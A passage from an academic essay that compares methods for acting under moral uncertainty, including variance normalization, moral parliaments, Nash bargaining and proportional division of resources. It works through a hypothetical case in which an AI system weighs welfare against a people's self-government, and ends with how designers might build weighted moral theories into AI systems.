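MacAskill and colleagues know about these problems but still tentatively prefer the narrow version in their book, for two reasons. It offers a principled solution to what they call infectious incomparability, the problem that options which can't be compared on one theory may become incomparable overall. It is also easier to use, because a broad method requires knowing where an option stands among all possible options. They doubt that cycles expose anyone to a money pump, a series of trades that leaves a person with something strictly worse than she started with, and they cite Arif Ahmed's work. In *Second Thoughts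 About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson (2022) replies that Ahmed's defence fails if the person reasons backwards from the last trade even to a very limited extent.

MacAskill and Ord helped to write both the book and the 2020 paper, but the paper favours the broad version. One reason is the cycles, and the more important one is that a narrow method cannot treat some decisions as mattering more than others on a given theory. Whether to tell a lie may matter little on utilitarianism and a great deal on Kant's ethics. Under a narrow method, if authorship is slightly at stake in the choice of a new road surface, the self-authorship theory has as much influence over that choice as over whether to end self-government. Holists therefore have a strong reason to prefer the broad version.

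### When rare stakes help

To normalize broadly, MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord average a theory's variance over all the option sets a decision-maker might face, weighting each set by her prior probability of facing it. They then divide the theory's values by the square root of that average.

Suppose every set has two options. If their values differ by d, each is d/2 from the mean and the variance is d²/4. Suppose also that the two options differ in welfare by 1 in every set, but differ in authorship in only 1% of sets, also by 1. Each difference is in its theory's own unit.

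- On the self-authorship theory, the expected variance is 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025. Its square root is 0.05, so a gap of 1 becomes 1/0.05 = 20.
- On the welfare theory, the expected variance is 0.25. Its square root is 0.5, so a gap of 1 becomes 2.

If the Handover case is one of the sets in which authorship is at stake, a credence of 0.1 in self-authorship gives Keep a score of 0.1 × 20 = 2.0 and Hand over a score of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Keep wins at a credence that was far too low for it to win under the narrow version. The table shows the results for other distributions of stakes.

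| Where the stakes lie | Normalized gap for authorship | Normalized gap for welfare | Keep | Hand over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship in 1% of sets, welfare equally in all | 20 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Authorship and welfare equally in all sets | 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Authorship in 1% of sets, welfare 1,000 times larger in those sets | 20 | about 20 | 2.0 | about 18 |

In the last row, nearly all of the welfare theory's variance comes from the same 1% of sets. The method therefore favors a theory with rare stakes only when the rival theory's stakes are in other sets.

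If the welfare gap is the same in every set, Keep wins when the share of sets in which authorship is at stake is less than (p / (1 − p))², where p is the credence. This limit is about 18% for a credence of 0.3, 1.2% for 0.1, and 0.01% for 0.01. Equalizing the average gap instead of the variance would raise the limit at a credence of 0.1 to about 11%. So which holistic claims succeed depends heavily on whether influence includes the size of an improvement.

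Keep's win in the first row also depends on the size of the welfare gap in the authorship sets. Keep wins only if that gap is less than about 1.11 times the ordinary one. If it is twice the ordinary one, Hand over wins by about 3.5 to 2.0. A permanent transfer of all collective decisions probably affects welfare far more than an ordinary decision does, so the last row represents the Handover case better than the first row does. The method helps a holist more with choices that matter little to welfare, such as whether to keep a ceremonial assembly that costs almost nothing.

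Variance normalization is still an important improvement over plain expected choice-worthiness. The normalized welfare gap in these sets can't exceed 20, however many people gain from handing over, because a larger gap also raises the standard deviation we divide it by. Keep therefore wins at any credence above 0.5. Without normalization, and with self-authorship worth 8 billion good lives, Keep lost even at a credence of 0.99 when more than 79 trillion people stood to gain.

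The result also depends on the form of the holistic theory. If authorship is a matter of degree, many everyday decisions affect it slightly. When the gap in each of the other 99% of sets is 0.01, the normalized authorship gap in the Handover case is still 19.9, and Keep still wins the case in the first row. When the everyday gap is 0.1, the normalized gap falls to about 14 and Keep loses, 1.4 to 1.8. A holist who thinks every decision affects self-government a little therefore has less influence over the decision that could end it.

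Caring about more kinds of wholes similarly reduces a theory's influence over each one. Suppose a holistic theory also values languages and ecosystems, and each of the three goods is at stake in a different 1% of sets. The normalized gap for authorship falls from 20 to about 11.5, and Keep loses, 1.2 to 1.8, even though the theory values self-government as much as before. MacAskill and colleagues' objection about Meursault, for whom each remaining value became more important as he gave up the others, applies here in reverse.

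### How much depends on the prior

In the last row of the table, Hand over won by 18 to 2.0. Suppose we add a one-in-a-million chance of a decision in which welfare stakes are another 1,000 times larger and authorship is not at stake, such as whether to prevent an enormous catastrophe. The welfare theory's standard deviation rises about tenfold, and its normalized gap in the Handover case falls from about 20 to 2. Keep then wins by 2.0 to 1.8. If authorship is also 1,000 times more at stake in that unlikely decision, the authorship theory's normalized gap falls to about 2 as well, and Hand over wins by 1.8 to 0.2. Two designers who agree about both theories, their credences and the Handover case could therefore disagree about the recommendation because of a possibility with a prior probability of one in a million.

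MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord use the decision-maker's *fundamental prior* about which options she will face, meaning the credences she would start from before any evidence. If they used her current expectations instead, the exchange rate would change whenever she learned something. On a subjective view of probability, this prior is just a psychological fact about her, while on an objective view, rationality constrains it.

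Gustafsson thinks it implausible that what a conscientious person should do now depends on priors she had in the past. He also agrees with Marcus Pivato that nothing justifies this choice of probabilities except the theory's need for them.

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord accept that a broad method is hard to use, but reply that they are describing what makes a decision correct, not which procedure people should follow. This doesn't help the designer of an AI system, who needs a procedure and would have to choose the prior herself. If she bases the list of decisions on what such systems do now, the end of self-government will hardly appear on it, and holism will have great influence over a decision that puts self-government at stake. If she bases the list on speculation about the far future, self-government may be at stake in a large share of the decisions.

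How we count options also affects variance. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, four options have values of 18, 16, 6 and 0 on one theory and 10, 4, 4 and 22 on another, so both variances are 54. If the last option is split into two that differ in no relevant way, the variances become 59.2 and 66.2, and the second theory loses influence. Giving each option a size, as with the Borda rule, prevents this, because the two halves have the same total size as the original. Gustafsson objects that sizes don't help when somebody adds a duplicate to the menu. The duplicate has its own prior probability, so the original and the copy together have more weight than the original had alone.

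*Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post about joint work with MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, is more favourable to range normalization. Adding copies of existing options leaves the best and worst values unchanged, so range normalization passes the test that variance normalization fails. The post also tests whether irrelevant information affects the normalization. Suppose an AI system will learn the colour of the ink in a proposal before it acts. If we normalize over complete policies, which specify an action for each colour, the system can act differently on blue and black proposals. A random policy's good and bad choices then partly cancel out, which reduces the variance. If a theory has stakes only in this decision and the two colours are equally likely, its normalized gaps grow by a factor of about 1.4, even though ink colour doesn't matter according to any of the theories.

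This is a serious problem for normalizing over policies, but averaging the variance over option sets avoids it. If half of the Handover decisions came in blue ink and half in black, their combined contribution to the average would stay the same.

A comment on the post proposes giving an extra dollar the same value on every theory, to avoid having to consider remote possibilities. Another points out that this could go badly wrong for theories on which money hardly matters. For example, if a dollar does almost nothing for a people's self-government, the rule would have to multiply self-authorship's values by an enormous number to make that dollar count as much as it does for welfare.

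### Theories with infinite variance

Total welfare has no upper limit, so there are possible decisions with arbitrarily large welfare stakes. Range normalization cannot handle a theory that values total welfare, because the theory has no best option. MacAskill and colleagues note that the theory's variance can still be finite if the extreme cases are improbable enough, and they count this as an advantage of variance normalization.

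The requirement is demanding because variance grows with the square of the stakes. Prior probability has to fall more than a hundredfold with each tenfold increase in stakes. If decisions with ten times the stakes are only ten times less likely, each tenfold step up in stakes adds ten times as much to the expected variance as the step before, and the sum is infinite.

If the welfare theory's variance were infinite, its unlimited stakes would leave it with no influence, which is the reverse of swamping. As we include larger populations in the calculation, its standard deviation grows without limit and its normalized gap in the Handover case shrinks towards zero. Keep would then win at any credence above zero in self-authorship, provided that the self-authorship theory has a finite variance.

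A designer could avoid this by ignoring decisions above some maximum size, but the maximum would then determine the exchange rate. With the probabilities just described, raising the maximum a hundredfold makes every normalized welfare gap about ten times smaller. She could also adopt a prior that falls steeply enough, but she would find it hard to defend that choice without mentioning the result she wanted from it.

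### Choices that are worse on every theory

Gustafsson objects that a method of this kind can require a series of choices that is worse in expectation according to every theory the decision-maker gives any credence. His example uses two abstract theories, but it works equally well with welfare and self-authorship.

Suppose an AI system has a credence of 0.5 in each theory, and a forthcoming argument will raise its credence in one of them to 0.6. If its credence in the welfare theory rises, the system will be able to gain 1 unit of welfare by giving up 3 units of self-authorship. If its credence in the self-authorship theory rises, it will be able to gain 1 unit of self-authorship by giving up 3 units of welfare. The two theories' units don't need to be comparable.

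Narrow variance normalization turns every choice between two options into a weighted vote, so the system takes the gain in both cases. If the welfare theory is true, the argument has a 0.6 chance of favouring it, so the expected result compared with refusing both trades is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 units of welfare. If the self-authorship theory is true, the expected result is −0.6 units of self-authorship. Refusing both trades therefore has the better expected result whichever theory is true, and we can see this without comparing the theories.

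Gustafsson also gives a more complicated version in which a random event settles the stakes, since it may look suspicious that the argument determines them. With the same shift to 0.6, the method's choices have an expected value of 5.3 on each theory, compared with 6 for always taking the safe option. My Favourite Theory, My Favourite Option, the Borda rule and range normalization all give the same bad result if they consider only the options at hand.

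One reply is that the system should adopt the best plan at the start and follow it whatever happens. Gustafsson answers that this makes the system ignore moral evidence it receives later, and gives the starting moment a special status for no clear reason. This is a serious drawback for a system that is supposed to respond to better arguments.

A broad method with a fixed prior avoids the sequential objection because it uses the same exchange rate in every decision. Gustafsson accepts that anyone who maximizes expected value at a constant exchange rate, even an arbitrary one, will never follow a plan that is worse on every theory. If the rate in the example is one to one, the system turns down both trades. His objections to the prior still apply to the broad version, but they are weaker than the sequential objection, and he ends by suggesting that maximizing expected moral value may still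 be the best approach, even if the comparisons between theories are arbitrary. But the designer must keep the prior fixed, because if she revises it as the system learns more about which decisions it will face, the exchange rate will change and the problem can return.

### Whether anyone can be unfair to a theory

Sepielli argues that we owe fairness to people, not theories, so letting the self-authorship theory lose every decision does not wrong it. If little is at stake according to a theory, a method should represent those stakes as small.

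MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord disagree among themselves about whether equal say has any bearing on how theories really compare, but they defend it for two more modest purposes. If no true comparison exists, we still need some scale in order to act, and one that favours neither theory is reasonable. If a true comparison does exist, we may still want to depart from it to prevent fanaticism. In their example, someone is 99.9999% sure of utilitarianism and gives the rest of her credence to a view that forbids lying unless the lie does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. On the natural comparison, she should almost never lie, even to save billions.

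The book uses variance normalization only where theories are incomparable. Sepielli's objection is weaker in those cases because nobody can say that one theory's stakes are really smaller than another's.

The restriction also affects which holistic theories the method covers. Variance normalization suits a purely holistic theory, but an additive hybrid shares a unit with the welfare theory. MacAskill and colleagues normalize theories that share a unit as one group to preserve the comparisons between them, so the designer has to choose k again.

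Neutrality has a drawback even when theories are incomparable. Suppose a theory values only flags having the correct proportions. If flags are at stake in 1% of sets, always to the same degree, the normalized gap is 20, the same as for the end of self-government. The method can't treat flags as less important, because on the flag theory nothing else matters. The designer can give the theory a very low credence, but it can still win if its stakes are rare enough. With a credence of 0.001 against 0.999 in the welfare theory, the flag theory wins if flags are at stake in fewer than about one in a million sets and the welfare gap is the same in every set. This would do limited harm, since the theory would settle very few decisions. But it shows that holism can win under this method because its concerns seldom arise, whether or not they are important.

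In a footnote, MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggest a more speculative use of variance normalization that doesn't require moral uncertainty. A government might be sure that human well-being and the environment both matter but have no way to compare them. It could normalize welfarist and environmental value and weigh them equally when deciding whether to fund development programmes that help people but damage nature. This would give ecosystems far more influence than a credence of 0.1 does. However, the equal weights would come from the government's judgement that the two values deserve them, and a designer who built those weights into an AI system would have hard-coded the importance of ecosystems.

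## Bargaining and voting in a moral parliament

A moral parliament limits the influence of high stakes by giving each theory votes in proportion to its credence. Nick Bostrom sketched the idea, which he was developing with Toby Ord, in *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?* (2009). The theories' delegates bargain for one another's support and then vote, and the morally uncertain person acts on the result. In Bostrom's example, a person has 10% credence in total utilitarianism and 90% in egoism. She would mostly live selfishly, but the utilitarian delegates could give way on most issues in return for getting their way on the one they care about most. She might then donate part of her income to research on threats to humanity's survival.

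Under an ordinary majority vote, 90 egoists out of 100 delegates would win every vote and have no reason to bargain. Bostrom therefore added a trick, which Newberry and Ord adopt. The delegates negotiate and vote in the belief that the parliament uses *proportional chances voting*, in which an option with 10% of the votes has a 10% chance of winning. In fact, the option with the most votes wins. The false belief gives a majority a reason to make concessions, because each vote against it appears to increase its chance of losing. Choosing the winner by vote count avoids the risk that a random draw would select an option almost every delegate opposed.

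Newberry and Ord illustrate the negotiation with an example in which Kira chooses between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Of her 100 delegates, 40 care only about human welfare and want the pie, which she would enjoy most. Another 30 count the welfare of pigs but not of clams, 10 count all animals, and 20 hold that eating pork is always wrong. Kira's favourite theory recommends the pie, and the linguine is the option most likely to be permissible, at 50%. But 60 delegates strongly oppose the pie, 10 strongly oppose the clams, and nobody strongly opposes the curry. Newberry and Ord think the delegates would most plausibly settle on the curry, although it isn't the first choice of many of them.

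None of this requires a common unit. A welfare delegate must know how much one motion matters compared with another on the welfare theory, and an authorship delegate must know the same for the self-authorship theory, but neither has to compare a good life with a people's self-government. Multiplying all of a theory's values by a million doesn't change how its delegates rank possible deals, or how many delegates it has, which depends on its credence. A lexical theory with a credence of one in a billion, which settled the Handover case under expected choice-worthiness, has a billionth of the votes here. Theories that only rank options are at a disadvantage, though, because their delegates can't tell how many small concessions a large one is worth.

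### Trading votes in the Handover case

Suppose the credence in self-authorship is 0.1, so the parliament has 90 welfare delegates and 10 authorship delegates. It has to settle the choice between Keep and Hand over and 19 ordinary motions, and the two groups disagree on all 20. The welfare delegates value winning any motion at 1. The authorship delegates value winning the Handover motion at 10 and each ordinary motion at 0.1. Each group measures value in its own unit.

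| | Authorship delegates | Welfare delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total without a trade | 0.1 × (10 + 19 × 0.1) = 1.19 | 0.9 × 20 = 18 |
| Authorship side gives up its ordinary votes and gets Keep | 10 | 19 |

Both groups prefer the trade, so all 100 delegates vote for Keep, and it wins at a credence of 0.1. The deal depends on the false belief. If the welfare delegates knew that a plurality decides, they would expect to win all 20 motions and would refuse an offer that left them with 19.

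The numbers also depend on the assumption that a permanent transfer of power matters no more to welfare than an ordinary motion. If the welfare delegates instead value the Handover motion at 100, both groups consider it worth 100 ordinary motions. Whatever one group gave up would then matter as much to it as to the other, so no trade would benefit both. Each group votes for its own option, and the welfare side wins every motion by 90 to 10. The authorship delegates believed they had a 10% chance of winning each motion, but the option with the most votes always wins.

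Keep can lose even when the two groups' rates are still far apart. When the authorship delegates give up a 10% chance on each of 19 motions, the welfare delegates gain the equivalent of 1.9 ordinary motions. If the welfare delegates value the Handover motion at 10 ordinary motions, they will offer at most 19 votes in return, or another 19% chance of Keep. The authorship delegates would accept, since the chance of Keep seems to rise from 10% to 29%. But Hand over then wins by 71 votes to 29, and the authorship delegates gain nothing for the votes they gave up on the other motions. They need to gain more than 40 votes for Keep to have a majority, and the welfare delegates will trade that many only if they value the Handover motion at less than 4.75 ordinary ones (1.9 divided by 0.4).

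A large population doesn't by itself make that condition harder to meet. If every motion affects everybody, a population a million times larger raises the welfare stakes of all 20 motions by the same factor, and the groups make the same deals. A long future is more of a problem, because an ordinary motion might affect people for ten years, while handing over affects everyone who will ever live there. The welfare delegates may therefore value handing over at thousands of ordinary motions. The authorship delegates may also care more about a permanent loss, but they still have only 19 small concessions to offer.

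### Compromise and goods that cannot be divided

Delegates can also agree on an option that no group ranks first. One example is the choice between Keep, Share and Hand over in the community of 1,000, with self-authorship as a matter of degree. If the credence in self-authorship is 0.3 and each group votes for its favourite, the welfare delegates expect 0.7 × 10 = 7 good lives and the authorship delegates expect 0.3 × S. Share gives them 8 good lives and 0.5 × S, so both groups do better by voting for it. This holds for any credence in self-authorship between 0.2 and 0.5.

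At a credence of 0.1, the welfare delegates expect 9 good lives without a deal, so they won't all vote for Share, but they would agree to give it some votes. With 40 votes for Share and 60 for Hand over, they expect 9.2 good lives, and the authorship delegates expect 0.2 × S instead of 0.1 × S. Hand over then wins the count. As with the trade for 29 votes, the delegates bargain over chances that play no part in the plurality rule.

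Newberry and Ord regard compromise as an advantage of the parliament over expected choice-worthiness. If we plot each option's value on one theory against its value on the other, expected choice-worthiness never selects a point below the straight line that joins Keep and Hand over. Share lies above that line, but if it brought only 4 good lives it would lie below it, and no credence and no value of S would make it win. Newberry and Ord suggest that a parliament could choose such an option. This is doubtful if the delegates maximize expected value and believe in proportional chances. Every point on the line then represents a lottery between Keep and Hand over, and no option below the line is better for both groups than the lottery they already expect. They would have to dislike risk to agree on such an option.

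Share is a compromise only if half of self-authorship is worth something. A holist might think that a people with shared authority no longer governs itself at all. Share would then be worth nothing to her delegates, so they would have no reason to vote for it. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, describe a similar difficulty with individual rights. A trolley will kill two strangers unless someone pushes a man, George, into its path. A bystander could dangle George's legs over the track instead, so that he survives and the trolley kills only one stranger. But this still violates George's right, so it doesn't even partly satisfy the theory that forbids pushing him.

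Delegates have other ways to deal with a good they can't divide. Newberry and Ord let them propose new options. If handing over is so bad because it is permanent, delegates could propose that the institutions take over for ten years and the people then decide again. They could also make the outcome depend on facts that nobody yet knows. Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods*, a guide from a research organization that studies how to allocate charitable funds, calls such deals wagers and says they will probably be among the most common bargains.

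Suppose handing over would improve each life by either 0.1% or 1.9% of a good life, with equal probability, and the AI system will find out which before it acts. The average gain is still 1%, so at a credence of 0.1 the welfare delegates expect 9 good lives without a deal. If all the delegates agree to choose Keep when the gain is small and Hand over when it is large, the welfare delegates expect 0.5 × 19 = 9.5, and the chance of Keep rises from 10% to 50%. All 100 delegates vote the same way in either case, so the bargain still holds when the votes are counted by plurality. It protects self-government only when handing over would add little welfare, but it does so at a credence of 0.1, even if any sharing of authority would destroy self-government.

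### Bundled decisions and voting cycles

The trade for Keep was possible because the delegates had 20 motions to vote on. If the Handover motion had come up alone, the authorship delegates would have had nothing to offer and would have lost 90 to 10. With 1,000 ordinary motions, they could win a majority for Keep even if the welfare delegates valued the Handover motion at almost 250 ordinary ones, as long as the authorship delegates valued it even more. A minority with one overriding concern therefore does best when the parliament settles as many questions as possible together.

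Newberry and Ord describe a dilemma about how many decisions a moral parliament should make at once. If it makes them one at a time, a group can't give way now, when little is at stake for it, in exchange for getting its way later. The parliament can therefore make a series of choices that every theory ranks below some other series. Meeting once to settle every choice the agent will ever face avoids this problem, but nobody could work out what the parliament would decide.

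They recommend convening the parliament for decisions where it seems appropriate, such as those with more than trivial moral stakes. This is sensible advice for a person with limited time, but it is unhelpful for a holistic minority because it removes the small motions on which the minority could trade its votes for support on the large one.

Majority voting can also produce cycles. The three theories with credences of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 that produced a cycle under narrow variance normalization produce the same one here. In a parliament of 100 delegates, Share again beats Keep, Hand over beats Share, and Keep beats Hand over. If the parliament votes on two options and then votes between the winner and the third, the third option always wins, so whoever sets the order determines the people's future.

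A single vote on all three options avoids the cycle but gives the holists a bad result. Their rankings rule out a deal within the motion, so each group votes for its favourite. Hand over wins with 40 votes, although 60 delegates would prefer Keep. Newberry and Ord call the cycles a major theoretical defect. They add that avoiding fanaticism almost necessarily brings some such defect, because of the choice between recklessness, timidity and intransitivity that Beckstead established for uncertainty about facts.

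### Bargaining without a vote

A parliament is hard to apply partly because Newberry and Ord don't say which of several possible bargains the delegates would reach. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, drop the vote and use a precise solution from the mathematician John Nash. It starts from a *disagreement point*, which is what each theory would get if bargaining failed. For two theories with credences p₁ and p₂, the solution is the option x that maximizes

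(u₁(x) − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂(x) − d₂)^p₂,

where u is the value of the option on each theory and d is the value of the disagreement point. The options include lotteries. Multiplying all of one theory's values by a constant multiplies the whole product by a constant and leaves the best option unchanged, so the method needs no exchange rate between theories.

Theories don't literally bargain, so there is no fact about what would happen if they failed to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several candidates for the disagreement point d: the worst available value on each theory, the expected result of letting a theory chosen at random decide, with probabilities equal to the credences, or something outside the calculation, such as doing nothing.

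With the worst available values and only two options, the solution is the same as picking a theory at random, weighted by credence, and following it. In the Handover case, with a credence of 0.1 in the holistic theory, the AI system should choose Keep with probability 0.1 and Hand over with probability 0.9, whatever S is and however many people gain. If we add Share and treat authorship as a matter of degree, the solution at a credence of 0.1 is an even chance of Share or Hand over, and at credences from 0.2 to 0.5 it is Share for certain. The holistic theory now has some influence at every credence, but at low credences this influence is a chance that the system chooses an option the theory ranks above Hand over.

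The disagreement point can reintroduce the problem that Botch caused for the Borda rule. Suppose the community would lose 10 good lives under Botch, making it the worst option for welfare. If the disagreement point uses the worst of all available options, the welfare theory then appears to have more to lose from a failure to agree, and the chance of Keep in a contest with Hand over doubles from 10% to 20%. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest taking the worst value only among options that no other option beats on every theory. That removes Botch, since Keep beats it on both theories.

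The same mechanism can bring back fanaticism. Suppose that failure to agree would leave the community of 1,000 with 1,000 fewer good lives than Keep, and that the self-authorship theory ranks this outcome equal to Hand over. The welfare theory then has so much to gain from any agreement that its bargaining position is weak. With a credence of only 0.01 in self-authorship, the Nash solution is to choose Keep for certain. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think it unclear whether real cases ever meet these conditions, because that depends on the choice of disagreement point. Still, a designer who picked "no decision at all" as the natural disagreement point could unintentionally give a holistic theory a near-veto.

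Bundling matters as much here as in the parliament. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who has equal credence in utilitarianism and common-sense morality and faces two choices. She must either kill one person or let two die, and she must give $1 million either to local homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. Each pair in the table gives the value on utilitarianism, then the value on common-sense morality.

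| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | +10, −10 | +9, +9 |
| Support homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, +10 |

If Jenny bargains over both choices together, she lets two people die and gives the money to reduce extinction risk, which is worth 9 on each theory. If she bargains over them separately, she tosses a coin for each, which is worth 0 on average on both theories. Maximizing expected choice-worthiness leads to the same choices whether she combines them or not, provided the theories treat the two issues as separable. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider bargaining's dependence on how choices are grouped a serious objection to it, since any grouping looks arbitrary unless a single decision covers a whole life.

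They also doubt that the method favours the right kind of compromise. Many people who can't decide between a charity for poor people and one for animals want to split their money. The Nash solution can recommend an even split, but it ranks tossing a coin and sending all the money to the winner just as highly, because both options give each theory the same expected value. Few people who want to split their donations would be equally happy with the coin toss. Likewise, a holist who welcomed a guaranteed share of authority for the people might be appalled by a lottery over the people's whole future, although the method can rank the two equally.

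### Dividing resources in proportion to credence

Kaczmarek and colleagues start from the intuition that people who are uncertain between moral theories should often split their resources between them. In their central case, Jane wants to give away her fortune and is torn between a theory that favours deworming pills for distant children and one that favours local soup kitchens. They think she should divide the money in proportion to her credences. Maximising expected choice-worthiness rarely leads to such a split. If her credence is 0.6 in a theory on which a dollar for deworming is worth five times as much as a dollar for soup kitchens, and 0.4 in a theory on which the reverse is true, it tells her to give all the money to deworming.

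The Moral Marketplace Theory, their alternative, develops the proposal in Plant (2022), *Wheeling and dealing*. Each moral theory has a representative who owns a share of the decision-maker's resources equal to the decision-maker's credence in that theory. The representatives can spend their shares as they like or make contracts with each other. The disagreement point is the outcome if they make no contracts and each spends their own share. A contract must benefit both parties, and the Nash solution determines its terms.

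In one example, Jane splits her credence equally between total utilitarianism, which favours creating happy people, and anti-natalism, which holds that creating people wrongs them. A full donation to a fertility programme is worth 10 to the utilitarian and −10 to the anti-natalist. These values are reversed for contraception, while malaria prevention is worth 3 to both. If each theory's representative spends half the money on its favourite cause, the effects cancel out and both get 0. They therefore agree to spend everything on malaria prevention.

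This is the most favourable approach so far for holistic goods that money can protect. If an AI system managing a budget had a credence of 0.1 in theories that value languages or ecosystems for their own sake, it would spend a tenth of the budget as those theories recommend, or on something their representatives preferred. The theories would keep that share no matter how many individuals could benefit from the rest. However, this result follows directly from the assumption that theories own resources in proportion to their credence, and a welfare theorist could object that this assumption needs defending.

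The approach helps less when the choice is indivisible. For such cases, Kaczmarek and colleagues consider giving each representative a lottery ticket whose chance of winning equals the credence in its theory. The representatives can make contracts before the draw, and the winner then decides. A second version avoids randomizing by choosing the option with the greatest chance of winning after all the contracts are made. Kaczmarek and colleagues disagree among themselves about the first version. One finds a lottery with a 10% chance of pushing George plausible, and another finds it wildly unattractive. In the Handover case with only Keep and Hand over as options, the first version gives Keep a 10% chance and the second gives it none.

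Contracts can help when a middling option is good enough on both theories. In a flooded mine, rescuers can save either 10 giraffes or 20 canaries, or leave both shafts alone, in which case 6 giraffes and 12 canaries survive. On a theory that counts all the animals equally, the three options are worth 10, 20 and 18. On one that counts a canary as a quarter of a giraffe, they are worth 10, 5 and 9. With equal credences, the draw is worth 15 on the first theory and 7.5 on the second, so both representatives prefer the certainty of 18 and 9. (Kaczmarek and colleagues give 16 and 8 for the last option, which leads to the same contract.)

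If handing over brought no gain in welfare, expected choice-worthiness would recommend Keep at any credence above zero in the holistic theory. In the Moral Marketplace, however, an indifferent representative has no reason to sign a contract. Kaczmarek and colleagues treat either use of that representative's share as appropriate, because they don't want a small credence in a demanding theory to oblige people to give away their savings. By the same reasoning, a designer could not count on the welfare representative to help preserve self-government, even though helping would sacrifice no welfare.

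To answer the problem about Jenny, they propose that the options in a decision should be the plans that the agent is able to decide on at the time. Jenny can decide on any of the four combinations, so she should bargain over both choices together, but no ordinary person can decide on a plan for the rest of her life. An AI that could weigh much longer plans than a person can would have to bargain over more decisions at once. Oddly, better planning could then change its recommendation about self-government even if nobody had learned anything new about morality or the people.

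The dispute about bargaining is still open. In their 2019 paper, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively rank it below at least one version of expected choice-worthiness. Kaczmarek and colleagues quote the version published in 2024 as finding bargaining neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior.

### A working parliament without holists

Anyone can try several of these rules in the Moral Parliament Tool, which Rethink Priorities released in 2024 to help donors divide money between causes. Users choose worldviews, decide how many delegates each gets, and select a rule for allocating money to some of 19 hypothetical projects. The worldviews include several kinds of utilitarianism and other forms of consequentialism, a person-affecting view, egalitarianism, Kantianism and common sense.

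None of these is holistic. The tool defines a worldview by the weight it gives to different kinds of creatures, to present and future individuals, to creating good things versus preventing bad ones, to risk, and to three types of value: pleasure and pain, flourishing, and justice and equity. Users can change every weight, but no combination gives value to a language or a self-governing people beyond what individuals get from it. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that more dimensions could be added.

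Some of the projects, such as Artists without Borders and the Svalbard Global Book Vault, would interest a holist. Rethink Priorities lists both at 0.00 on a worldview called Total Welfarist Consequentialism, compared with 137.42 for Lawyers for Chickens. The value of the arts project is presumably tiny rather than zero, because Rethink Priorities reports that the project ranks first on almost every worldview if its scale is increased enough. That ranking would still count art only as a benefit to individuals and give no weight to the value of a culture as a whole.

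We can still work out how the rules would treat a holistic party. Suppose it has 10% of the delegates and cares only about a project that protects ecosystems, while the other 90% care only about a welfare project. By default, the tool assumes that the value of a project rises with the square root of its funding.

| Rule | Share of the budget for ecosystems |
|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory, plurality, ranked choice or Borda | 0 |
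| Expected choice-worthiness, if full funding of either project is worth the same | about 1.2% |
| Proportional division or Nash bargaining | 10% |
| Approval voting | anything from 0 to 36%, depending on how ties are broken |

In the last row, delegates approve any allocation that gives them at least 80% of the value of their ideal one. The welfare delegates get that much when their project receives at least 64% of the budget, so they approve every allocation that gives ecosystems up to 36%. The holists approve only allocations that give ecosystems at least 64%, but they are always outnumbered. The share ecosystems receive therefore depends on the rule for choosing among the allocations that the majority approves.

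Bargaining gives the holists 10% because the tool, like the Moral Marketplace, lets each party spend its own share if they can't agree. The holists are unlikely to do better. According to the guide to the tool's methods, a compromise project usually has to be at least half as good as each party's favourite, and few projects meet that test across very different worldviews.

The choice of rule also mattered a great deal when Rethink Priorities modelled a real group, the effective altruism movement, whose members try to find the most effective ways of doing good. It used a 2019 survey of the movement to build a parliament with about two thirds utilitarian delegates. Under expected choice-worthiness, the money went to shrimp welfare and AI projects, and under ranked choice voting it all went to shrimp welfare. Approval voting and the two bargaining methods spread it across several causes.

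A designer who wanted to add holists to such a parliament would have to decide how they bargain as well as what they value. Rethink Priorities warns that deontologists, who judge acts by duties and prohibitions, might behave differently in a parliament from delegates who want more of some good. A holist who thinks a people's self-government limits what others may do to that people might too. Her delegates might refuse a deal that accepts small violations on 19 ordinary motions to prevent a large one on the twentieth, and they would then lose all 20.

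## Building weighted moral theories into AI systems

After choosing a form of holism, a credence and a method, a designer needs a scoring function for each theory and a program that combines the scores. Each function takes a description of an option and returns a number or a rank. The program can combine the scores during training, so that the system learns a policy that reflects the compromise between theories, or at run time, scoring the options afresh for each decision. Combining them at run time lets the designer change the credences between decisions.

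A scoring function can only use the features that the system records. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Baum and Slavkovik (2025) divide a machine's moral decisions into three stages. The machine first identifies the morally relevant features of each option and uses them to evaluate it, then sorts the options into permissible and impermissible, and finally selects a permissible one.

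Their example is a content moderation system that must decide whether to remove the war photograph known as "Napalm Girl", which shows a naked child. They list six features of the post, including the hour of posting and the author's name, and treat three as morally relevant: the child's nakedness, the photograph's place in the public domain, and its historical importance. On these features, leaving the photograph up gets two good marks and one bad mark, while removing it gets one of each. Counting only good marks favours leaving it up by 2 to 1. If an option needs two good marks to be permissible, only leaving it up is permissible. If a single bad mark rules an option out, neither is permissible.

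Baum and Slavkovik connect the photograph's historical importance with the preservation of collective memory. A holist might value that memory for the society's own sake, while an individualist might value it for what it does for people. A system that doesn't record historical importance can't give it weight on either view. The same problem arises in the Handover case if the system describes outcomes only by how well each person fares. Keep and Hand over then differ only by 10 good lives. This description leaves out what the holistic theory values, so credence in that theory makes no difference.

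### Two voting rules in a trolley world

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) describes an early experiment in training programs to act on two moral theories at once. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Ecoffet and Lehman gave each theory its own reward function and wanted each theory's influence to depend on the credence assigned to it, not on the scale of its rewards.

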